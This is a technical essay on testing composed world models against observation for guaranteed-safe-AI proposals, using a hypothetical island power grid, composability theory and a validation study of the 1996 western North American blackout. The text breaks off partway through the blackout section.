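# Testing composed world models as a whole against observation

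## What are composed world models, and why must they be validated against observation?

A world model is a description that predicts how the relevant part of the world changes in response to actions. Engineers and scientists have used world models for decades, mostly calling them simulators. A flight simulator contains one, and so does the software a health ministry uses to estimate how far an epidemic will spread if schools stay open. Some AI safety researchers want to use world models for a more demanding purpose. They want to let powerful AI systems act only after a mathematical proof that the consequences will stay within agreed limits, and such a proof must be based on some description of the world.

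Few people can write such a description of a large system in one piece, so developers build it from modules. A module is a part of a world model that developers build and check separately and that exchanges values with other parts. The interface between two modules consists of the variables that pass between them and each variable's meaning, units and permitted range. A composed world model is a set of modules joined through their interfaces.

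Suppose an island has one power plant, one grid and about fifty thousand consumers, and its utility wants to hand control of the plant to an AI system. The utility commissions a model with three modules. The plant module takes the controller's instructions and computes how much power the plant delivers, given how fast its turbine can pick up load. The demand module takes the hour, the weather and the price of electricity and computes how much power the islanders draw. The grid module takes both figures and computes the frequency of the alternating current. This frequency stays near 50 hertz while supply matches demand, falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. It then goes back into the plant module, because a real plant reacts to the frequency and disconnects itself if it strays too far. The interface between the plant and grid modules therefore has two variables,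 delivered power (say, 0 to 200 megawatts) and frequency (say, 47 to 52 hertz).

Verification means checking that a model is correctly implemented, or proving that a system meets a specification relative to a model. For example, an engineer verifies the grid module when she confirms that its code solves its equations correctly, which requires no observations of the real grid. Validation means checking a model's predictions against observations of the real world, for a stated use. To validate the model, she runs it with last January's weather and the plant's actual instructions, then compares the predicted frequency with the logged one. The use must be stated because a model that is accurate enough for planning the winter's fuel purchases may be useless for predicting what happens in the ten seconds after a cable fails.

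### Guaranteed safe AI

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the proposal that relies most heavily on world models. It uses the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, and the safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an inspectable certificate that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

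Some specifications can be checked without a world model. A verifier can check "The controller never orders more than 200 megawatts" by analysing the controller alone, because it concerns only the controller's output. Checking "The hospital never loses power" requires a world model, because it concerns what happens on the island after the order goes out. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish between relations of input to output and relations of input to outcome. Most of what people mean by safety concerns outcomes.

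The strictest form of guarantee is a formal proof that the system will always meet the specification, for all inputs. A weaker form is a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation. An even weaker form is an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computing time, for cases where no proof is found or nobody can define the bad outcome formally. All of these depend on the world model, which, by the paper's definition, should cover every possible future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing too much.

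The island shows why that requirement is hard to meet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the specification is that the frequency never falls below 49 hertz. The demand module permits any pattern of consumption in which demand rises by at most 20 megawatts in ten seconds, a limit based on several years of records. The verifier proves that the plant can keep up with every pattern the module permits. Then one evening a television final ends, kettles and ovens go on all over the island, and demand jumps by 35 megawatts in ten seconds. The plant falls behind, the frequency drops below 49 hertz, and protective switches cut off half the town.

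The proof is correct. It shows that the frequency stays above 49 hertz if demand never rises faster than 20 megawatts in ten seconds. Once demand on the island rose faster than that, the theorem no longer guaranteed anything about the frequency.

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how the assurance from a proof depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the proof covers n time steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, one should believe that the real system will meet the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one-minute steps, a day has 1,440 of them, so the assurance for a day is about 24 percent if ε is one in a thousand and about 99.86 percent if ε is one in a million. The proof is the same in both cases. Further proving cannot establish ε, which has to be estimated by comparing the model with observations of the real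 system.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rate different ways of obtaining a world model on a scale from 0 to 5, according to how much safety each would give if it succeeded. The right-hand column below applies their scale to the island.

| Level | World model | On the island |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the implementation | A controller trained on old operating data |
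| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts frequency from logs and has no readable parts |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which developers test by checking that it gives enough credence to models humans have made | A learned system that proposes many cause-and-effect accounts of the island, among them the ones power engineers already use |
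| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited | The same kind of account, after power engineers have read all of it |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | Turbine and cable models derived from mechanics and electromagnetism |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | "The controller never orders more than 200 megawatts" |

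At Level 4, a simplified model is a "sound abstraction" if it allows for everything the detailed physics could do, though it may allow for more. For example, a cable model can be sound if it sometimes predicts overheating where none would occur, but not if it misses even one real case of overheating.

Engineers have written models by hand for settings they know or control, such as aircraft controllers, and the authors place those models at Level 4 or 5. They doubt that hand-written models will be accurate enough for human users, economies or ecosystems, so those models would have to be learned from data or written as programs by language models. They expect the programs written by language models to reach Level 2 or 3, possibly 4, and name predictive accuracy as one of the main challenges for this approach. Models learned directly from data have a related weakness, because many learning methods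 give confident but wrong predictions in situations their training data didn't cover.

Models higher on the scale rely less on observation, but they still need it. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough for safety, because the questions that matter also depend on the starting conditions. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on what human cells are like, which nobody can deduce from the laws of physics. The same is true of the state of the thirty-year-old cable on the island.

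The paper introduces the word "compositional" at Level 4. Deriving a usable model from physics would take an immense amount of computation. To reduce it, the authors suggest using approximate models as modules of one another, much as science treats a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. These models describe the same material at different scales, whereas the island's modules describe different things that act on one another. The paper comes closer to the island's arrangement when it allows a single system to mix levels, with rigorous models for the engineered parts and weaker ones for the social surroundings. The plant module might then reach Level 4, while the demand module, which is about people, stays well below it.

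To model people, the authors recommend specifying a set of things a person might do rather than predicting what the person will do. The verifier must then establish safety for every action in the set. The 20-megawatt limit in the island's demand module works this way. A set that is too narrow would omit the surge in demand on the night of the television final, but no controller could pass if the set allowed surges of any size. The right width depends on how the islanders behave.

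### Why developers want modules

The oldest reason for building in modules is division of labour. The turbine's manufacturer knows the turbine, the utility knows its cables, and neither knows much about how people behave, for example when a football match ends. Modules are also easier to audit, because an expert can read a turbine model from beginning to end, which nobody can do with a model of a whole island. Good modules can also be reused, since the next island may have the same turbine.

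The use of AI to write models is another reason to check them against observation. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a research programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Ammann plans for many AI agents to write models, specifications and proofs in parallel, each on its own copy, with software merging the results. The software would store the work as structured objects rather than text, so that agents can take large world models apart and query the pieces. Organisations would pass verified components to one another with their assurance claims intact. Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people will have to understand and audit.

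Auditing each module separately, however, does not test the joined model. The manufacturer validates the plant module by feeding in recorded frequencies and comparing the computed power with the measured power. The utility validates the grid module the same way, using recorded supply and demand. In the joined model, the modules instead take each other's outputs as inputs, including any errors. The frequency the grid module computes also changes what the plant module does next, which changes the frequency again, and none of the separate audits included that loop. The composed model can therefore contain interaction errors, which appear only when the modules run together, even though each module is accurate enough by its own tests. Finding these errors requires a whole-model test, which is any test that runs the modules together and compares the result with observation.

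### The ARIA programme as of October 2026

ARIA's programme, also named Safeguarded AI, is an attempt to turn this framework into working tools. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page gives the budget as £59 million. The original plan centred on a "gatekeeper", which ARIA (2025) described as AI built to identify and mitigate the safety risks of other AI agents. A successful demonstration was meant to help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

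Much of that plan has changed. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning side. In a November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explained why he had stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. He said that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and that many of the abilities he had meant to fund would probably arrive anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that no team would win. ARIA (2026) reported in April that Nora Ammann had taken over as director. In version 2.0 of her thesis, she confirms that the £18 million earmarked for fine-tuning models has gone to tooling. She also considers timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow less likely than before, and focuses instead on strengthening society's resilience.

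The theory strand still aims at a common foundation for "hybrid, compositional modelling", which would let people combine modelling languages that today are used separately. For the island, a single formal object would contain a turbine modelled in differential equations, a probabilistic demand model and a neural network controller. Ammann compares the boldest form of this ambition to the 1970 relational model, on which the database language SQL is based. ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes the intended proof certificates as arguments that "a controller composed with a world model satisfies its specification", which is almost unchanged from the 2024 framework.

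The applications have moved further, and the programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects. ARIA has dropped a planned second funding call for cyber-physical systems, which include power grids. Earlier cyber-physical projects will run to their scheduled end, and a few may be extended. Energy grid balancing remains on the list of possible domains, and under the thesis the programme still aims to reach such systems as the tools mature. The newest activity is also in security. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with the next deadline on 31 October 2026.

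Security software is probably the easier place to start, since a proof about a firewall needs assumptions about hardware and attackers but none about the weather or the habits of fifty thousand households. Even so, on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA asks for machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions" and then has a separate partner attack each verified system. For scientific models, in fields such as climate and epidemiology, the thesis suggests that the target of verification may have to shift from correctness to consistency. Consistency is useful, but three modules can agree with one another and still be wrong about the island. The thesis does plan for run-time monitoring, which would compare incoming observations with the model, but only after the controller has started running the system.

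How far a guarantee can be trusted for something like the island's grid therefore depends on what whole-model tests can catch, especially how many of the interaction errors, and on the conditions to which their results apply. Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because testing an AI system supports conclusions only about conditions sufficiently like those of the test. They defend the feasibility of accurate world models against sceptics, but tests of a world model have the same limit, and people most want guarantees for conditions that are rare, new or too dangerous to try out.

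## How can a composed model be wrong when each module passes its own tests?

Interaction errors, which appear only when the modules run together, have several sources. A common one is a missing coupling, where one part of the real system affects another but no interface carries the effect. Suppose many islanders have rooftop solar panels that switch off when the grid frequency falls. The demand module does not take frequency as an input, so in the composed model the panels keep running. The module's developers had no reason to notice, because they validated it on ordinary days, when the frequency hardly moved.

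Software makes it easy to omit interactions between modules. Spiegel, Reynolds and Brogan (2005), in *A Case Study of Model Context for Simulation Composability and Reusability*, examined what it takes to reuse a small simulation inside a larger one. Strictly, modellers should state how every type of object acts on every other type. In practice, they can leave out pairs that don't affect each other if the software assumes that unstated pairs don't interact. When someone later connects components from different developers, the software makes the same assumption about new pairs that nobody has considered.

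### Meanings, assumptions and ranges

Two modules can define the same interface variable differently. Suppose the turbine's manufacturer measures "delivered power" at the generator, but in the grid module it means the power that reaches the cables after the plant's own pumps and fans have used 6 megawatts. Each module matches its own records, but once the utility joins them, the model overstates the island's supply by 6 megawatts. An automatic check of the interface misses the error because both figures are in megawatts and lie between 0 and 200.

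Davis (2006) notes in *Composability* that "temperature" in military models may refer to a surface, to an average along a path into the ocean, or to the air on a battlefield full of hot vehicles. He separates several questions that people tend to treat as one: whether one model can read the other's data, whether both take the data to mean the same thing in this context, whether the sending model calculates the figure in a way that suits the receiving model, and whether the assumptions behind the calculation are true.

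Two modules can also rest on contradictory assumptions. Suppose the island has a 10-megawatt battery. The plant module's developers assumed that the battery is held in reserve to support the turbine, while the demand module's developers assumed that it discharges every evening to reduce the peak. If the manufacturer ran its tests in the daytime and the utility tested evening demand, both assumptions fit the records. On an evening when the turbine needs support, the composed model counts the same 10 megawatts twice.

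Reading each module's assumptions beforehand would catch some of these conflicts if modellers had written them down. Spiegel and his co-authors tested how well people can reconstruct unwritten assumptions. They gave nine students and faculty members a description of a very simple model of a smooth sphere falling through a fluid, and two weeks to list the conditions under which it would stop being valid. The pooled list had 29 entries, and the researchers did not claim it was complete. The best participant found 21 of them, and the next two found 19 and 16. One entry was the assumption that the sphere interacts with nothing outside the model. Anyone who connects the model to another one breaks that assumption and has to replace it with an exact account of the interactions.

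One module can also put another in conditions it was not tested for. The falling-sphere model ignores the extra drag that appears near the speed of sound and assumes uniform air density. If someone connects it to a cannon model, the sphere arrives at 800 metres per second and climbs into thinner air. Spiegel and colleagues note that gunners in the First World War discovered the effect of thin air by accident, when shells fired above the supposed best angle flew further than expected. The falling-sphere model still returns an answer, because 800 metres per second is a valid input.

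Falkenhainer and Forbus (1991) proposed that modellers record "operating assumptions", such as the assumption that a machine is running steadily, to show which behaviour an approximation holds for. The interface's permitted range is a poor substitute. The island's interface allows frequencies from 47 to 52 hertz, but the manufacturer may have tested the plant module only between 49.5 and 50.5. The interface would then accept the 48 hertz that the grid module sends in a crisis, even though the plant module was never tested at that frequency.

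Finally, exchanging values between modules only at intervals introduces numerical error. Suppose the real plant corrects a frequency deviation smoothly, at a rate per second equal to half the remaining deviation. A drop of 0.1 hertz then shrinks to less than 0.01 hertz within five seconds. In the composed model, the modules exchange values only every five seconds, and the plant module holds its correction rate constant between exchanges. Correcting at the initial 0.05 hertz per second for the whole interval adds 0.25 hertz, which turns the drop of 0.1 hertz into an excess of 0.15. The next interval turns that into a drop of 0.225. The model shows a growing oscillation that the real island does not have, although each module solved its own equations exactly. Developers can find this error without observations by halving the interval and checking whether the answer changes. However, they cannot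 always shorten the interval, because simulation software may have a fixed time step, which Davis lists among the built-in limits that can affect a model's validity.

### How feedback amplifies small errors

Suppose the utility discovers the missing solar coupling and adds it. The grid and demand modules now form a loop, in which a shortage of power lowers the frequency, the lower frequency switches off solar panels, and the loss of the panels deepens the shortage. Let u be the initial shortage in megawatts, y the total shortage, and z the fall in frequency in tenths of a hertz. If the plant's output stays fixed and all effects are proportional, then

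y = k1·z + u

z = k2·y

The gain k1 says how many megawatts of solar power switch off for each tenth of a hertz, and k2 says how many tenths of a hertz the frequency falls for each missing megawatt. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

y = u / (1 − k1·k2)

The product k1·k2 is the loop gain. If both gains are truly 0.95, the loop gain is 0.9025. A shortage of 1 megawatt then causes the loss of another 0.9025, which causes the loss of a further 0.81, and so on, for a total of about 10.3 megawatts.

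The table shows the composed model's predictions when the gains in both modules are off by the same percentage. The last column repeats the calculation for an island where both true gains are 0.3.

| Error in each module's gain | Modelled loop gain (true gains 0.95) | Predicted amplification (true gains 0.95) | Predicted amplification (true gains 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5% | 0.815 | 5.4 | 1.09 |
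| −3% | 0.849 | 6.6 | 1.09 |
| 0 | 0.9025 | 10.3 | 1.10 |
| +3% | 0.957 | 23.5 | 1.11 |
| +5% | 0.995 | 200 | 1.11 |
| +6% | 1.014 | unstable | 1.11 |

If the utility accepts any module whose gain is within 5 percent of the measured value, every module can pass while the composed model predicts anything from a fivefold to a two-hundredfold amplification. With gains 6 percent too high, the loop gain exceeds 1, each round is larger than the last, and the model predicts that any disturbance will bring down the grid. The formula still gives an amplification of about −71, and a program that only solves the two equations would report that number.

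A one percent error in the loop gain L changes the predicted shortage by about L/(1 − L) percent, which is large when L is close to 1 because the denominator is small. The change is about 9.3 percent when L is 0.9025 but only 0.1 percent when L is 0.09. A module that passes its tests can therefore be accurate enough to use on one island but not on another.

Understating the gains is the worse mistake for a safety guarantee, because the model then makes the grid look more stable than it is. If both true gains were 1.007 and each module estimated its own at 0.95, an error of less than 6 percent, the model would predict tenfold amplification on an island where any disturbance would actually grow without limit. Engineers found a similar mismatch after the 1996 blackout in western North America, when their model showed oscillations dying away although the real ones had grown. If one module overstates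 its gain and the other understates it, the errors may instead cancel, making the combined prediction look accurate.

Some loops reduce errors. A turbine's governor adds power when the frequency falls, so it opposes the disturbance and the formula becomes y = u/(1 + k1·k2). With both gains at 0.95, overstating each by 3 percent changes the prediction by less than 3 percent. Whether a loop amplifies or dampens errors depends on how the modules are connected, which testing each module separately doesn't cover.

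### Composability theory

American defence agencies have decades of experience joining simulations. *Theory and Practice for Simulation Interconnection* (Page, 2002) traces the practice to 1983, when the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began networking vehicle simulators so that crews could train together. In the 1990s the Department of Defense adopted the High Level Architecture, a common standard for exchanging data between separately built simulations during a run. Page concludes that the community became reasonably good at getting data to flow but had no good way of reasoning about what the connected simulations meant.

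The theory that grew out of this experience distinguishes syntactic from semantic composability. In *Models, Composability, and Validity*, Weisel (2004) defines components as syntactically composable if developers have built them so that they can be connected, and as semantically composable if the models inside them can be meaningfully composed. The plant and grid modules whose figures for "delivered power" differ by 6 megawatts are syntactically but not semantically composable.

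Mikel Petty and Eric Weisel defined semantic composability mathematically. They treat a model as a computable function, one that a program can calculate, on lists of whole numbers. They compose two models by feeding the output of one into the other, and measure the validity of the result against a "perfect model", an imaginary function whose outputs always match those of the real system. Composing two computable functions always gives another computable function. *A Verification Framework for Component-Based Modeling and Simulation* (2023) concludes from this that any set of models can be composed if the composition exists, but that the result is not guaranteed to be useful.

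A composed model can be invalid even when every module in it is valid. Suppose a module counts as valid if its output is always within 0.1 hertz (for frequency) or 1 megawatt (for power) of the perfect model's. A real power plant delivers 100 megawatts when the grid frequency is at least 47.5 hertz and disconnects itself below that, and the plant module reproduces this rule perfectly. If the real frequency falls to 47.4 hertz and the grid module predicts 47.5, both modules are still valid, but the composed model predicts 100 megawatts when the real plant delivers none.

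Modellers sometimes credit Petty with a stronger claim. On a modellers' mailing list, a colleague recalled a proof by him that "you cannot make any assertions" about the validity of a composition of two valid models. Waites (2021), in *Credibility "for EACH USE"*, replied that this was very likely true in general, asked to see the proof, and described special cases where one can say something. The plant example supports only the claim that validity does not carry over automatically; under further conditions it can. Petty (2010), in *Modeling and Validation Challenges for Complex Systems*, lists "validity under composition" and "weakest link validity" among the challenges and recommends validating both the components and the composition. In the plant example, the composed result is much worse than that of the weakest component, which was off by a single unit.

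Choosing modules from a library is also computationally hard. Page and Opper studied the problem of deciding whether a collection of components contains a valid combination that meets a set of objectives. They proved that the problem is NP-complete even in its easiest version, which assumes that a combination can be judged from written descriptions of its parts. This means that no known method solves every case quickly as the library grows. Petty, Weisel and Mielke added the case in which two models each satisfy an objective but their combination does not, which they called "anti-emergent".

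*Towards Semantic Model Composition via Experiments* (Peng, Ewald and Uhrmacher, 2014) describes software that looks for such cases. Each model comes with the properties its developers have confirmed and the settings under which they hold. When a user joins two models, the software repeats the experiments behind those properties on the combined model and warns the user about any property that fails. In the paper's basic predator-prey model, foxes and rabbits both survive with a probability of at least 80 percent within certain ranges of birth, death and hunting rates. The software can check whether that still holds after the user adds wolves that hunt the same rabbits.

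The predator-prey equations show why a composed model might be wrong even when each module passes its own tests. Predators die at a rate d and multiply at a rate c for each available rabbit, so their numbers hold steady when there are d/c rabbits. With d = 0.7 and c = 0.014, foxes need 50 rabbits. Suppose wolves need 70. Either predator can survive when it alone hunts the rabbits, but when both do, the foxes keep the rabbits near 50 and the wolves die out, because of competition that neither two-species model includes.

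A failed property calls for a closer look but may not be an error. If real wolves also disappear when foxes arrive, the composed model is right and the property doesn't carry over. If they survive, the model is missing something, perhaps the sheep that the wolves also eat. Only observation can tell these cases apart, but the software compares models only with other models. Such checks also require a lot of computation for large models. Szabo and Teo (2012), in *An analysis of the cost of validating semantic composability*, compared four validation approaches on a queueing model with 1,000 components. Petty and Weisel's formalism, which leaves time out, required a seventh as much computation as a method that accounts for it.

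### When module accuracy carries over

In a chain of modules, the error of the composed prediction depends on each module's own error and on how strongly later modules respond to their inputs. Suppose the grid module's frequency is wrong by at most e1, the plant module's power is wrong by at most e2 when it receives the correct frequency, and the plant module's output changes by at most K megawatts per unit of frequency. The composed prediction is then wrong by at most e2 + K·e1. The plant that disconnects itself has no such K, because an arbitrarily small change in frequency can switch off 100 megawatts. Where the response is gradual, developers can calculate K from the module. But e1 and e2 must hold under every condition in which they intend to use the model, and tests establish them only within the tested range.

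Loops need a stronger condition, and control engineers use the small-gain theorem, which applies to two systems that feed each other. A system's gain is the largest factor by which it can magnify a signal, measured, for example, by the signal's highest value over a whole run. If the product of the two gains is less than 1, the loop is stable, and a bounded disturbance produces a bounded response. The theorem also covers systems that change over time and whose output is not proportional to their input.

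The same reasoning limits the growth of errors. Let e1 and e2 now be the errors of the demand and grid modules when each receives the real input, and let g1 and g2 be the largest factors by which the modules magnify a change in their inputs. In the composed run, the predicted shortage is wrong by at most e1, plus g1 times the error in the frequency. The frequency is wrong by at most e2, plus g2 times the error in the shortage. Combining the two gives

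error in y ≤ (e1 + g1·e2) / (1 − g1·g2)

provided that g1·g2 is less than 1. If each module is wrong by at most 0.1 and both gains are 0.3, the composed error is at most 0.14. If both gains are 0.95, it can reach 2.

To use this bound, developers must know how large the module errors become at the values the real loop will produce, including in a crisis. They must also know that the two modelled connections are the only ones. The theorem is conservative because it does not account for whether the feedback opposes the disturbance. A strong governor can hold the frequency steady with a loop gain well above 1, but the theorem is inconclusive in that case.

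Computer scientists use assume-guarantee contracts for a similar purpose. A contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. The plant's contract might be that delivered power stays within 3 megawatts of the controller's order as long as the frequency has stayed between 49 and 51 hertz. The grid's contract might be that the frequency stays in that range as long as delivered power has stayed within 3 megawatts of the order and demand has risen by no more than 20 megawatts in ten seconds.

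The two contracts can rely on each other without circular reasoning if the frequency starts within its limits and each guarantee for the next moment depends only on what has happened up to now. The plant and the grid then both meet their guarantees for the next moment, and each can rely on the other's guarantee for the moment after. Nobody has to predict the exact frequency, and developers can replace a module with any other that meets the same contract. This makes contracts attractive for the exchange of verified components that Ammann envisages.

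Verification proves that the contracts fit together, and validation tests whether the real plant, grid and fifty thousand consumers keep to them. The surge after the television final, for example, exceeds the contracts' limit on demand. A contract can also fail while its stated assumptions hold, if the model leaves out a coupling. If the plant's cooling water comes from a pump in the town, a local power cut can stop the turbine while the frequency is still 50 hertz.

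Numerical error from exchanging values is the easiest to control, given the right kind of model. Waites describes a system whose rate of change is the sum of two parts, A and B. A program can let A act alone for a short time h, then B alone for the same time, and repeat. Physicists use this method, called operator splitting, to calculate the paths of particles in a synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator, with one model near the magnets and another far from them.

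The error comes from applying the two parts in turn when in reality they act at the same time. If A and B are matrices, the error in a single step is about (h²/2)·(BA − AB), so it disappears when the order doesn't matter. A run of fixed length needs a number of steps proportional to 1/h, so the total error is roughly proportional to h. Shorter steps improve predictions about the real system only if A and B together contain everything that changes it. If the solar panels' response to frequency is in neither module, shorter steps bring the calculation closer to the behaviour of an island without that response.

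## What does an end-to-end prediction check do, and what has it caught?

An end-to-end prediction check is the most direct kind of whole-model test. The tester feeds the composed model the conditions recorded on a real occasion, runs the modules together, and compares the final outputs with what happened.

Suppose that one evening last March a boiler fault on the island cut the plant's output by 15 megawatts, and the utility wants to use the episode to test its model. It first chooses the outputs that matter for the stated use. If the controller has to keep the frequency above 49 hertz, the important output is the lowest frequency in the minute after the fault. The average frequency over the evening would be a poor choice, since almost any model gets that right. Next, the utility sets a tolerance, say 0.1 hertz, before running the model, because people who have seen the result are tempted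 to pick a tolerance that it meets.

The utility then enters the starting conditions, such as the frequency and the battery's charge just before the fault. It also enters everything that acted on the system from outside the model: the hour, the weather, the price of electricity, the controller's instructions and the moment the boiler failed. From then on, the modules must compute the values they exchange. A tester who gave the plant module the recorded frequency would break the loop between plant and grid and be testing a single module again.

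The episode should also be one that the developers did not use to build or tune the model. In its teaching material, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME, 2025) reserves the word "prediction" for outputs whose corresponding measurements were not used to develop the model.

### Comparing the prediction with the record

Suppose the model predicts a low of 49.32 hertz and the log shows 49.20. The difference of 0.12 hertz is not necessarily the model's error. The frequency meter has an error of its own, the recorded inputs are imprecise, and the software solves the equations only approximately. The V&V 20 standard from ASME, written for fluid flow and heat transfer, deals with this by comparing two quantities:

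E = S − D

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

S is the simulated value and D the measured one, so E is the difference between them. The three terms under the root are the standard uncertainties from the numerical solution, the inputs and the measurement, which are assumed to be independent. If E is much larger than u_val, the model is wrong by roughly E, but if E is smaller, the uncertainties alone could explain the difference.

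If the three uncertainties for the island are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.02 hertz, u_val is about 0.046 hertz and E is 2.6 times as large. The model's own error is probably within two u_val of E, which is between 0.03 and 0.21 hertz. The model almost certainly makes the grid look steadier than it is, and it fails the check because the best estimate of its error exceeds the tolerance.

In a worked example from ASME (2026), by contrast, a model predicts that a projectile will travel 86.61 metres, and the measured range is 80.26 metres, so the difference E is 6.35 metres. The prediction has an uncertainty of 6.52 metres, from the model's inputs and numerical solution, and the measurement has an uncertainty of 2.01 metres, which gives a combined uncertainty u_val of about 6.8 metres. ASME (2026) calls the 6.35 metres the model's bias and attributes it to imperfect physics. But E is smaller than u_val,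 so the test cannot distinguish faulty physics from a wrong value for the drag coefficient, the input that affects the range most.

Poor data therefore make a check easy to pass. If the utility knew the size of the boiler fault only roughly and u_input were 0.2 hertz, the same difference of 0.12 hertz would not be evidence of an error in the model. Testers should report u_val with any pass. In a composed model, they also have to calculate u_input with the modules joined, because a feedback loop amplifies a mistake in the inputs just as it amplifies a real disturbance.

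The result is also narrow. ASME's *Verification and Validation in Computations* describes these standards as quantifying accuracy "for specified variables at specified validation points". On the island, that means one output on one evening in March, and the tested range is made up of such points.

### One-step predictions and free runs

A tester can run the model in two ways. In a one-step check, the model predicts each state from the recorded state before it. In a free run, the model receives a recorded state only at the start and then predicts each state from its own previous prediction.

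Errors compound in a free run. Let b be the error that the model adds in each step, always in the same direction, and let a be the factor by which an existing error grows or shrinks from one step to the next. After n steps the error is

eₙ = b·(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹)

Suppose b is 0.01 hertz. After 20 steps, the error is about 0.05 hertz if a is 0.8, 0.2 hertz if a is 1, and 0.57 hertz if a is 1.1. A one-step check gives an error of 0.01 hertz in all three cases. This limitation affects estimates of ε in the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues, where ε is the probability that the model is wrong at any one step. Counting how often one-step predictions miss by more than 0.1 hertz could give an ε near zero for a model whose free run is off by more than half a hertz after 20 steps.

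One-step checks can also hide a missing coupling, such as the omitted effect of frequency on the island's solar panels. With one-second steps, each step starts from the recorded demand, which already reflects all the panels that have switched off. The model misses only those that switch off in the next second, which may be too few to notice, whereas in a free run it misses all of them.

Planning with a world model, or training an AI system inside one, depends on free runs. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) gives a formula for an AI agent's expected reward in which each predicted observation replaces the last real one as the model's input. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) lists compounding prediction errors among the open challenges.

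In a free run of a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, even an excellent model will drift away from the record within weeks, because nobody can measure the starting conditions exactly. Testers of long climate runs therefore compare averages, seasonal cycles, and the size and frequency of fluctuations with the record, since a model can get these right even when its individual days are wrong.

### The blackout of 10 August 1996

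On the afternoon of August 10, 1996, the power grid of western North America split into four disconnected islands, affecting 7.49 million customers. In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) tested whether the region's standard computer model could reproduce the minutes before the break-up. All three were engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the Pacific Northwest's transmission network.

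That day the Northwest was sending large amounts of power south over an alternating-current link to California and a separate direct-current line. Two major lines were already out of service. At 15:42:37 a third sagged close to a tree, arced and disconnected. The 1,300 megawatts it had been carrying shifted to other lines, loading some to 115 percent of their thermal rating, and voltages along the lower Columbia River dropped. About five minutes later, two smaller lines failed. At almost the same moment, protection equipment at the McNary power plant malfunctioned and began disconnecting generators, thirteen in all. Power then began to surge back and forth across the grid about once every four seconds.

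Two automatic controls made things worse. The first adjusts power plants to restore the frequency and the scheduled flows between regions. It replaced the lost McNary power mainly with power from dams further up the Columbia, which put more load on lines already strained. The second held the power on the direct-current line constant until voltages fell and the line's converters hit their limits. The line's power then began to swing too. At 15:48:52 the link to California disconnected and the grid split apart.

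Engineers describe such swings by their damping, which is positive if each swing is smaller than the last, zero if the swings stay the same size, and negative if they grow. In the recordings, damping was near zero at first, −2.66 percent after the upriver dams had picked up load, and −7.62 percent just before the break-up. At −7.62 percent, each swing is about 1.6 times as large as the one before.

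To test the model, Kosterev and his co-authors reconstructed the power flows just before the second round of line failures from control-room data. They then ran the recorded sequence of events through a simulation program, using the standard database of the Western Systems Coordinating Council (WSCC), the utilities' regional coordinating body. The database was a composed model in the full sense, since individual utilities had each supplied the data for their own equipment. The engineers judged the result by four criteria:

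1. the frequency and damping of the swings, and how both changed as the disturbance went on
2. the direct-current line's change from constant to oscillating power
3. the average course of voltages, line flows and system frequency
4. the timing of the swings at different places relative to one another

The simulated grid did not collapse. Its swings were well damped, its voltages did not fall, and power on the direct-current line stayed constant. After the McNary generators disconnected, the simulated frequency fell only 60 percent as far as the recorded frequency.

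The engineers then changed five parts of the model.

| Part of the grid | Standard database | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-current line | Two terminals, simplified controls | Four terminals, with the controls that act at each level |
| Automatic control of power plants | Absent, as is usual in such simulations | Present at three large dams |
| Large steam turbines | Raise their output when the frequency falls | No response within the time simulated |
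| Voltage control on the lower Columbia | Plant-level controls missing | Plant-level controls, generator limits and an operator's intervention |
| Consumers in the Northwest and Canada | Draw a constant current whatever the voltage | A mixture of electric motors and other loads |

Most of these changes fixed a particular mismatch. Removing the steam turbines' response brought the simulated frequency very close to the recorded one, and adding the voltage controls did the same for voltages on the lower Columbia. The new model of the direct-current line reproduced the line's change of behaviour. But after these four changes, the simulated grid still had more damping than the real one. The engineers changed the loads last, to improve the fit. They had an independent reason to include motors, because air conditioners and irrigation pumps were running all over the region that day, but they had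 no measurement of how many were running.

With all five changes, the simulated swings matched the recorded ones as follows.

| Stage | Recorded | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the swings | 0.266 Hz, damping near 0 | 0.247 Hz, damping 0 |
| After the dams picked up load | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

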